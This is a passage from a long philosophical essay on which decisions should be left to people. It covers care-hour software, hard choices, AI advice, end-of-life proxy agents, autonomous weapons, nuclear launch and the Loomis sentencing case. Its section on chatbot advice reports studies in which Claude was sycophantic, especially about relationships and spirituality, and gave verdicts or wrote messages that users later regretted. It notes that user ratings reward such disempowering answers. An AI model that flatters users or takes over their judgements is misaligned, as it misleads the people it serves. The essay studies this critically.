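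Robbins (2020) explains premise 1 in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* with a program that classifies photographs. "Man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive outputs. "Bad" is a thin evaluative output, which condemns something without describing it. "Suspicious" is a thick evaluative output, because it both describes and condemns. It might mean that someone in a ski mask is loitering alone and biting his fingernails, and that this is bad.

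Robbins would have the machine describe a man as "loitering" and "solitary" and let a person decide whether he is suspicious. Robbins imagines a white neighbourhood whose residents keep calling the police about "suspicious" people. Each call may force someone to deal with the police and signals that people like him are unwelcome. If the only reason for the label is that he is black, the people who used it should be held responsible for the harm. When a machine applies the label, there may be nobody who knows why.

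Some professions could adopt this division of labour easily. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that a judge can't rest a decision on "an approximation of previous cases unknown to you". She would give the judge an AI system that retrieves specific, well-documented cases for the judge to read.

Premise 1 is less clear-cut than Robbins's example suggests. "Loitering" already implies that someone has no good reason to be there, so a man waiting for a bus isn't loitering however long he stands. "Has stood near the door for twelve minutes" would be a better description. Even pure descriptions can mislead, because somebody has to choose which facts the software reports. In Mr Doyle's file, "fell twice in March" and "walks to the shop on Fridays" may both be true, and an officer who sees only one may well choose a different number of hours.

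Robbins gives the four reasons in premise 2 in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025). They have different strengths, as three test cases show.

**Essay marking.** An exam board can check marking software as it would check a new examiner, by comparing its marks with those of experienced examiners. Robbins could object that this measures only agreement, and that all the examiners may undervalue the same unusual essay. That is true, but it applies to the new examiner too. If agreement is enough to let her mark alone, then reason (a), that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, doesn't exclude the software. Reason (a) is stronger where experienced examiners disagree with one another, because the board then has no agreed standard for judging either the software or the new examiner.

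Reason (c), that a machine may change people's values, looks stronger here. Pupils who learn that the software gives higher marks to long sentences will write them, and in twenty years examiners may sincerely believe that good writing has long sentences. Human examiners' tastes also follow fashions, but they vary from one examiner to another, whereas one program could spread a single taste across a whole country. The board could ask people to mark a sample of essays without seeing the software's marks, and revise the criteria when the two sets of marks start to diverge. This check only works while some of those people still have tastes that the software hasn't shaped.

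Under Robbins's rule, content moderation software may report that a post contains a racial slur, but a person must decide whether the post is hateful. It may not be, for example if a victim is quoting the slur to complain about it. If a large social network has too many posts with slurs for moderators to read, it can write a rule that removes all of them. This would keep to the letter of Robbins's rule, because the software would only describe posts and people would have made the value judgement in advance. But they would have made it without seeing the victim's post, so it would be cruder than letting a language model take the context into account.

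Reason (d), that a machine can't give the considerations behind its verdict, applies to an image classifier that outputs only a label. But a language model marking an essay can point out that the third paragraph contradicts the first. This explanation may not describe what produced the mark, so it is weak evidence of how the model works, but a teacher can still check whether the paragraphs contradict each other.

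Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that making an assertion is an action, so only a moral agent can give or evaluate reasons. If they are right, the model's explanation is not a reason. The teacher can still read the two paragraphs, agree that they conflict and give this to the pupil as her own reason. But if she passes on the mark without reading the essay, nobody has judged it for a reason.

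The remaining reason is (b), that the machine isn't a moral agent. If the mark is fair, it isn't obvious why a moral agent has to give it. Perhaps somebody must be responsible for the mark, but the exam board can take that responsibility. Or perhaps the pupil deserves to have a person judge her work. Robbins would need something like this second argument, which is about respect, to defend a general ban on machine evaluation.

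### What an official owes the person judged

The philosopher Christine Susienka makes that argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026):

1. People owe one another recognition respect, the respect that someone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a doctor or an official makes a life-changing decision about a person in her charge, this respect requires her to grasp what is at stake for that person and to make the decision her own.
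3. A machine can do neither.

A person should therefore make such decisions, even if a machine would reach the same answer.

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. She calls what premise 2 demands "bearing the moral weight." She has in mind people who receive a life sentence, or who learn that nobody will pay for the treatment that could save them. Her concern is that if a judge merely reports a program's sentence, nobody has considered this defendant and concluded that he should spend his life in prison. This is separate from whether the decision is wrong or whether anyone will answer for it.

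She also thinks delegating such decisions harms the people who delegate them. A judge who has to apply a law to the person in front of her has reason to keep asking whether the law is just. Citizens who leave public decisions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society, and may lose faith in what other people could contribute to it.

Many governments seem to share her view. According to *The right to human decision*, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right in some form. The law professor Aziz Huq opposes it, although Susienka lists him among its supporters. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers the reasons for a general right and finds none good enough.

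Huq objects mainly to premise 2. He argues that we shouldn't assume a human decision shows a person more respect than a machine's. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, take a dislike to him and discuss his failings in public. Claimants who already face stigma might find a machine less humiliating. Huq also doesn't think the hope of mercy can support a right to a human decision, because mercy is at the official's discretion and nobody is entitled to it.

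The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it. Huq answers that if people had a right to human review, those with false stories would appeal too, those with money or education might appeal most often, and reviewers would make new mistakes. He points out that differences between federal judges' sentences grew, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with audits that find and repair faults for everyone.

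Most of this evidence is about accuracy, and Susienka has already granted that the machine may be accurate. It helps show what might be lost by having a human decide, but it doesn't show that people aren't owed a human decision. Huq says less about respect itself. He suspects that the demand for a human reviewer may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that the next generation may not share it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. But people can get used to disrespect, so a change in taste wouldn't settle what officials owe them. Huq admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the claim that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part in its decisions about them, though he doesn't find the claim compelling.

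His hurried official is a bigger problem for Susienka, because premise 2 applies to the official too. An officer who has never met Mr Doyle and spends four minutes on his file hasn't grasped what is at stake for him, so her signature shows him no more respect than a decision by the software would. A council that gives its officers sixty files a day can't defend their role by appealing to recognition.

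Premise 3 is safer, at least for now. Susienka points out that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotions and a human body, and don't share human vulnerability. Even if a future system could bear the moral weight of a decision, she doubts that people should hand the decision over to it, because it would not have a doctor's obligations to a patient. Showing that a machine could never acquire such obligations would require a further argument.

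She is less convincing when she objects that machines judge people by statistics about others, and that probabilities have no bearing on an individual case. An old man who has fallen twice is more likely to fall again, and a doctor who ignored this would treat him worse. Huq answers similar complaints by arguing that machines can use evidence about individuals and that people often rely on generalisations.

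Huq does find one situation where the kind of evidence matters, which is punishment. Suppose his laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he guesses that the screen is blue, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend's belief depends on the actual colour. Guesses from frequencies are good enough for many predictions but a poor basis for punishing someone, because people have little reason to behave well if the punishment doesn't depend on what they did. Mr Doyle's review is mostly about what will happen to him, so this objection hardly affects it.

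### People who would rather have the machine

Some people would prefer that a human not decide their case. A resident whom officers have dismissed for years because of her accent may trust a fair machine more than the next officer. But Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against assuming that machines will decide better because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve "special emotional and moral considerations". Langford (2020) asks critics of automated public decisions to keep in mind the trade-off between human and machine failures.

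Susienka doesn't want to stop people from having AI judges if they want them, though she thinks their wish should prompt some reflection on how society reached this point. That reflection may be overdue, but it won't get the resident a fair assessment this year. If officials owe the resident recognition, she should normally be able to waive it. Susienka's argument then supports a right to a human decision that the person judged may waive, which is weaker than a rule that a human must always decide.

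### Who should decide Mr Doyle's hours

The argument from responsibility still supports requiring the director of care to know the software's error rate and main weaknesses, be able to suspend it, and put her name to the decision to use it. If she can do this, the argument is no reason to keep an officer on every case, but if nobody at the council can, the officers should go on deciding.

Robbins's argument doesn't justify a ban, but it helps to show that the software's recommendation of "nine hours" is more than a measurement. It combines a description (Mr Doyle can't get out of the bath alone), a prediction (his risk of falling) and a judgement about whether his daily bath matters more than another resident's help with lunch. Councillors can settle many such judgements in advance, and software can apply them. But Mr Doyle might say that he would rather risk a fall than let a stranger wash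 him, and the council may have no policy on how much weight to give that preference. Without an agreed aim, nobody can calculate an error rate for such decisions, so an officer should judge the case.

Susienka's argument still holds for a smaller group of decisions, even where the software is more accurate. Nobody needs to bear the moral weight of renewing fourteen hours that everyone agrees on, but losing five of them could force Mr Doyle out of his home. Before any cut, an officer should visit him, listen to him and make up her own mind, then tell him the decision herself. She also needs the power to choose a different number from the software's, since otherwise she would only be passing on its decision.

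That power can do harm, some of it to other residents. As the earlier calculation showed, an officer can do more harm than good if she wrongly changes even one in a hundred of the software's correct recommendations. If she gives Mr Doyle hours that he doesn't need, someone else goes without. He may turn down the visit and accept the software's figure, but he can't demand a generous officer if his neighbours would lose hours as a result.

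The council can find out how much accuracy, if any, it loses by having a person decide. Officers could record their reasons whenever they depart from a recommended cut, and the council could check a year later how those residents were doing and who had gone short as a result. If the officers' changes made outcomes worse on average, councillors would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep a person making the decision, and they can't settle that by looking at the software's error rate.

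## Choices about one's own life

The arguments for having an officer decide Mr Doyle's hours are much weaker when people decide about themselves. Someone choosing a career doesn't have to defend her choice at an appeal, and she can waive any right to have a human judge her case. If an AI system could predict which job or husband would make her happiest, the argument from consequences would even support letting it choose. Many people would still refuse, and they would also refuse to let it choose their vote or their faith.

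In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, the philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2023) argues that whether to keep a decision from AI depends on whether a correct answer exists before anyone chooses. He rejects the explanation that the stakes are too high, because people already let AI systems trade shares and drive cars. He also thinks it isn't enough that a decision is personal. If one job really is ideal for you, he argues, it would be absurd to ignore that fact because it concerns you.

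### Hard choices

Kozlovski takes this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who examines why some choices are hard in *Hard Choices* (2017). She means choices in which one option is better in some ways, the other is better in other ways, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

Her simplest example is dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. To find out whether they are equally good, you add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the two desserts had been equal, the improved pie should now taste better than the sorbet. But you may well find that neither tastes better even now. In that case the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equal to it.

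More information wouldn't help, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Chang makes the same point about a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. The patient may find that neither is less painful, but that they aren't equally painful either.

She also rejects the idea that such choices are hard because the options have no common unit of value. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet anyone can tell which adds more to a life. She doubts that the options are beyond comparison, since people sometimes reach conclusions by reasoning about careers and marriages. She proposes instead that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are in the same neighbourhood of value but differ so much in kind that neither is better. A small improvement to one needn't make it the better option.

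The step from desserts to careers is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody can sample two careers before choosing, so it is harder to rule out ignorance as the reason the choice is hard. Chang accepts that people facing big choices are usually also ignorant, but she claims the choice might be just as hard if they weren't. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supports her with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student could accurately forecast how useful he would be in the war and how miserable she would be without him, he still wouldn't know how to weigh one against the other. Wang notes that a minority of philosophers disagree and think such choices are hard only because people don't know the answer. If the minority is right, a good enough machine might find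 the answer.

### Finding an answer and making one

In Kozlovski's example, someone must choose between working as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure, and as an accountant, which offers more financial security. She finds neither job better, but they aren't equal either, because an extra $500 a year for the accountant wouldn't settle the choice. Kozlovski compares people making most decisions to detectives looking for the best answer, and people making hard choices to authors. If she commits herself to art over security, she gives herself a reason she didn't have before and partly decides what kind of person she is. A machine can't discover that reason in advance because it doesn't exist until she commits. Kozlovski grants that an algorithm could easily pick one of the jobs, but objects that by following it she would give up the power to shape herself.

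Software can also conceal that a choice is hard. Wang explains that many AI agents combine several aims by giving each a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose music scores 9 for artistic pleasure and 3 for security, and accountancy scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, music wins by 6 to 5.5. If security gets 60% of the weight, accountancy wins by 6 to 5.4. Any set of weights produces either a winner or an exact tie, and the extra $500 would break the tie, so the calculation cannot represent options that are on a par. Someone who sees only the final scores may not realise that whoever set the weights made the choice.

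Another common method lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Both jobs would be on that list, but it might also include pairs that nobody finds hard to choose between, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A language model, by contrast, can describe a choice as hard and ask the user what she cares about, though it will usually give a verdict if she asks for one.

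In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes AI's help with careers, marriage and children. She calls it "unfortunate" that some technologists want to restrict machines to giving advice, partly because no government could enforce such a rule worldwide. She would let machines make many choices but design them to recognise the hard ones and bring in a person for those. She argues that in a hard choice, how the options compare never makes flipping a coin permissible.

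That seems too strict for choosing a dessert, since by her own account the sorbet and the pie are on a par. She could reply that you may flip a coin to save time, because that reason has nothing to do with how the desserts compare. Wang instead thinks it is fine to pick at random between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but that a coin toss would be an odd way for Sartre's student to decide about his mother. If that is right, stakes do matter among choices without a correct answer. They separate the ones worth agonising over from the ones anyone may leave to a coin or a chatbot, though they don't show which choices have a correct answer.

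A better objection to Kozlovski is that the commitment can come later. A woman who lets an AI system pick accountancy may commit herself to it, and ten years later her life may be as much her own as if she had picked the career herself. Plenty of people grow into lives that their parents chose or that they came to by chance. The AI system has then contributed no more than a coin toss would, and the commitment is hers. But she loses the chance to find out what she cares about while both careers are still open. If she discovers in her third year of training that she can't live without music, she will have to make the hard choice anyway, with fewer options. So Kozlovski's argument gives her a strong reason to think before a choice that closes off others, but it doesn't prove that she must make every such choice herself.

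### Friends, doctors and clergy

People have always let others guide their lives. Friends introduce future spouses, and clergy tell believers how to live. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best hasn't lost her autonomy, because autonomy seems to include the freedom to hand a choice over. Someone who hates choosing and hands decisions over to spend the time gardening has also decided how to live.

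This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must make all their own choices, but it applies to some ways of following an adviser better than others. A person who takes advice listens to a view and the reasons for it, and then chooses. A person who defers lets the adviser's judgement settle the matter but can still stop deferring. She knows why she trusts this adviser on this subject, notices how things turn out, and could name something that would change her mind. A person who surrenders lets the adviser decide even what counts as a good outcome, so nothing that happens could show her that the adviser was wrong.

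The freedom to delegate easily justifies taking advice, and deferring to an AI as long as one can stop. Surrender is harder to justify this way, because someone who has surrendered no longer exercises that freedom. A monk who vows obedience comes close to surrender, but he usually trains for years before his final vows and can read the rule he will live under. Deference is also less revocable when the decision itself is hard to undo. For example, a woman who marries because a chatbot persuaded her to will still be married after she stops consulting it.

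Most people who consult AI about their lives seem to be taking advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification, which suggests they were weighing the reasons.

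However, a chatbot can be a worse adviser than a friend because it may agree too readily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on conversations with about 639,000 users. In 6% of the conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found Claude sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree or praise, in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic says that a newer model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it. In the guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned seeking help elsewhere, although others may have done so without mentioning it.

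The figure for spirituality is relevant to faith, which Kozlovski's argument doesn't cover well. The question of whether God exists presumably has a correct answer, even if nobody can prove it. Taking a religion from an AI system is a problem because the system has no better access to that answer than the believer has. If it also tends to agree with her, like a priest who changes his doctrine whenever a parishioner objects, it may only make her more confident in the opinion she already had.

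### What people hand over to a chatbot

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of how often this kind of AI help goes wrong. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

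They illustrate these three axes with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might instead pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, which isn't what she believes. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values, but ask the chatbot to write her public comment to save time, and submit a text that misstates her position.

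The definition of disempowerment allows for deference. Sharma and colleagues point out that children rightly defer to parents and that adults sometimes choose to accept another person's authority. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself either. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars hasn't been disempowered, because that skill has nothing to do with her values.

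The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user really valued, so they measured the potential for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, during one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as most coding, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each axis. A user who regularly asked "what should I do?" about significant matters might count as moderate on the third axis, and one who outsourced many decisions in several parts of life might count as severe.

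According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort at least one of them, against less than 1% for software development. Although severe cases were rare, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

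Users mostly turned to Claude for help with personal decisions without Claude pushing them to. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or what to text back. Claude gave verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote the message. Some users asked what to write next dozens of times in one conversation, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

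In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent lovers, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped them write. Many regretted it immediately, and the researchers' summary includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Overall, about 1 in 5,500 conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief.

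In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential on any of the three axes got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trained its models only to win such ratings might therefore teach them to take over more of people's choices. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

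These figures are better evidence of how people use Claude than of how much harm it does. The ratings count handing over a moral judgement as a risk even if the user would have reached the same verdict after a month's thought, and they miss anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. The check on the ratings was also lenient: over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" from one and a "severe" from the other counted as agreement. The researchers looked at single conversations, but it would often take months of conversations to tell whether someone was deferring or had surrendered their judgement.

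Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Nobody has established why. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings.

### Moving in, saying sorry and voting

Anne asked the chatbot whether her father should move in with her. It can help her find out which benefits he would lose, what a stairlift costs and how often people of his age fall in an unfamiliar house. Mr Doyle can choose for himself whether to leave his flat, so that isn't Anne's decision. She still has to decide whether to offer him the room, and in this she resembles Sartre's student. Her father's company and safety may be on a par with her work, her privacy and her weekends.

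Anne can use Chang's whipped cream test, which adds a small improvement to one option, to find out whether more information would help. Suppose her employer lets her work from home one more day a week. If that settles the matter, the options were close and a few more facts may be useful. If she is just as torn as before, another forecast probably won't help, and she has to decide what kind of daughter she wants to be. She might still defer to an old friend who knows both her and her father. The chatbot has only her side of the story, and if she sounds exhausted or guilty, it may simply give the answer that fits that feeling. It also can't commit her to getting up at three in the morning when her father calls.

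Asking a chatbot to write an apology raises a different problem, because an apology is supposed to show that the person understands what they did and is sorry for it. Suppose Anne has shouted at her brother for never visiting, and she asks the chatbot to write to him. Kozlovski's argument gives her no reason to write the letter herself, because she already knows she should apologise and has no hard choice to make. But if the letter contains the sentence "I know how hard you find it to see Dad like this" and she has never had that thought, her brother will be forgiving her because of an understanding she hasn't shown.

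Reading the letter before sending it doesn't fully protect Anne. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI system's text doesn't by itself give someone control over the text's effects. The people in Sharma and colleagues' study who regretted their messages had that choice too. A better test is whether Anne could explain every sentence if her brother rang her about it. Writing a rough version first would make that easier. If she could explain it all, it hardly matters who found the words. People who struggle to write have long asked friends for help with difficult letters.

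A vote combines facts with values. Whether a tax would raise as much as a party promises is a factual question, and a good AI system may answer it better than the voter could. Whether society should put the worst off first or help those who would benefit most is a question of values, and one of Kozlovski's examples of a hard choice. Democracies tolerate voters who defer to their union by always voting as it recommends, and a voter who asks a chatbot which party fits her views is only taking advice.

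One voter who defers to an AI system will almost never change an election result, but millions who defer to the same few models might. A slight lean in one model would move all the voters who rely on it in the same direction, much as one faulty program could cut home care across the country. Unlike Anne's career, her vote also affects everyone else, so her freedom to run her own life doesn't fully cover how she casts it. And if she lets an AI agent fill in her ballot every time from what she once told it, her vote will reflect what she used to think. She could go back to filling it in herself at the next election, but only if she still has opinions of her own.

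### Speaking for someone who no longer can

Suppose that Mr Doyle has a severe stroke. He can't speak and isn't expected to recover, and his doctors ask Anne whether to continue treatment. She first has to find out what he would have wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that people who decide on a patient's behalf misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

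Sim and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI agent could do this job. In four workshops in Singapore, they asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, to make decisions for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust with the decision. The participants told the agent which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a fatal illness with the family in dispute. In each, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons, and their feedback went into the prompt for the next round.

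The participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7%, but in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent matched people's original choices in only 56 cases, about 75%. A single rule of attempting CPR in the first two scenarios and not in the last three would have matched 53. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but a stranger might have guessed something close to it, since the patients in the last three scenarios were much worse off. The agent's knowledge of each person therefore seems to have added little. The nine changes of mind are also a concern for a system meant to represent what people want, although some may have been real second thoughts.

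Participants were happiest using the agent to help them think. One woman said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", and another felt it was training her. Some wanted it to help their elderly parents talk about death. One man's mother had wanted a quiet death, but he panicked and told the doctor otherwise. A reliable record of a patient's wishes might help in such cases.

The participants disagreed about giving the agent authority. One woman would rather trust it than relatives who wanted her to live no matter what, and others hoped it would spare their children guilt or quarrels. One man thought the decision too painful for a bot to make, though he had agreed with it in four of the five scenarios. Another would trust only a doctor. Several wanted a human witness or signature. One participant found the agent too agreeable, and another worried that it would keep learning and drift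 from what she had told it. Sim and colleagues favour a compromise in which the agent acts as the patient's advocate, repeating and explaining his earlier wishes, while people make the decision. The study had 15 participants and used hypothetical illnesses, so it shows what some people might accept, but not whether such an agent would work at a bedside.

One participant's reasons show how much a record of preferences can miss. She chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. An agent that had learned only her views on pain and cost would have missed this reason and might have refused CPR on her behalf.

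If Mr Doyle left clear instructions that fit his condition, Anne should follow them, and an AI system that stored them could keep her from misremembering them in a panic. But his wishes may not cover his condition. Perhaps he once said that he never wanted to be "a vegetable", and the doctors now expect him to recognise her on good days. There may be no fact about what he would have wanted, and the options may be on a par. A commentary from the University of Oxford applies Chang's idea to medical treatment, and argues that even when the other reasons don't settle the choice, people should deliberate and choose actively rather than leave the matter to chance. By doing so they acknowledge how much is at stake, from the relief of suffering to the support of life.

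Kozlovski's reason for choosing oneself fits this case badly, because Anne would be writing the end of her father's story, not her own. The agent might even be more accurate than Anne if it had talked to him every week for years and she had not. But she can ask the nurses how he reacts when she holds his hand, and she can notice that he changed a good deal between 70, when he made a remark about vegetables, and 84.

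Mr Doyle might have preferred the agent anyway, and appointed it while he was well. That would have been his own choice, and he could have cancelled the appointment at any time before the stroke. But it would have taken effect just when he could no longer cancel it, so someone else would have to be able to overrule the agent for him.

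## Decisions on force, punishment and public entitlements

Mr Doyle could have chosen an agent to speak for him, but people don't choose the soldier who aims at them or the judge who sentences them. That may be why lists of decisions reserved for humans usually start with weapons, courts and public benefits. Governments have written down some of these limits, but several are not binding, and others apply only to the last step of a decision.

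### Weapons that choose their own targets

According to Jurist, the United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. States agree that the general laws of war apply to them, so whoever uses one must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. States disagree about whether these laws are enough.

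In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. They gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the work now has a timetable but states have not committed to a binding result.

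The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that in October Peru's ambassador proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol. A clear majority supported the idea during the conference. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold wants a treaty and is scathing about the result, but the changes to the draft explain why the mandate is so vague.

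Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war weren't written with automated targeting in mind. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control.

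The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards voluntary rules. In a working paper summarised by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty. It added that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it, and claimed that autonomous functions, used properly, can put civilians at less risk than weapons without them. Russia also holds that existing law is sufficient, and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The American position had hardened during 2026, according to a diplomat quoted by Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, and India and Turkey also supported it.

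The American claim about civilians is an argument from consequences, and it may be right about some weapons, because a machine can hold its fire for longer without risking a soldier's life. But that would justify using the weapons that have proved safer, and it is compatible with a ban on unpredictable ones. Voluntary rules are quicker to update, but they are also easier to abandon, and a government is most likely to want to abandon them during a war. The objection that a treaty creates separate rules for the states that ratify it applies to every treaty.

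Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons usually base their case on human responsibility, but its drafters must still decide what "meaningful human control" requires. Suppose a commander releases a drone to destroy tanks within a few square kilometres over the next twenty minutes. No one approves the individual strikes, but she has chosen the kind of target, the place and the time, and she can answer for what follows. If she releases it across a whole province for a month, she can foresee very little of what it will do. A treaty could limit the area, the duration and the type of target, or it could require a person to order every strike. The second rule is simpler, but it would also forbid a ship from automatically shooting down incoming missiles when its crew has no time to react.

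Both rules could fail to cover systems that only recommend targets. The American military's Maven system, for example, falls outside the UN definition as long as a person approves each strike, however little time that person has to decide.

### Nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had jointly said so. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022.

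The case for this rule is the strongest in this section. A mistake could kill millions of people, and no one could reverse it. The decision has also come up too rarely for anyone to measure an error rate. The strong presumption against irreversible acts therefore applies, and requiring a human to act before anything happens helps enforce it.

In 2019 two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system for ordering nuclear retaliation, because faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy who knew that retaliation was certain would also have less reason to strike first. But submarines that survive an attack already provide much of that deterrent, and their crews can wait for a human order. An automated system would add the risk of retaliating against an attack that never happened.

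In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch missiles, so his decision came at an earlier step than the one Biden and Xi discussed.

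Their statement does not address that step. It doesn't define human control or provide a means of verification, and a president who personally gives the order might do so because an AI system has reported an attack with 99% confidence. Like Babushkina's decision plug, the system would have supplied the only reason for the choice. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear powers have been more willing to promise that a human will give the order than to accept outside rules on the systems that inform it.

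### Sentences and judgments

Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the program's accuracy because its maker kept its workings secret, and that he had a right to be sentenced as an individual, not on the basis of group statistics.

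In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. Judges may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports must warn judges of the program's limits, including that it rests on group data.

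The requirement for independent factors protects defendants less than it appears to. When the score changed the sentence, a judge can still list enough other factors to justify the result, and an appeal court will have trouble telling this apart from a case where those factors would have led to the same sentence anyway. In the latter case, the judge didn't need the score.

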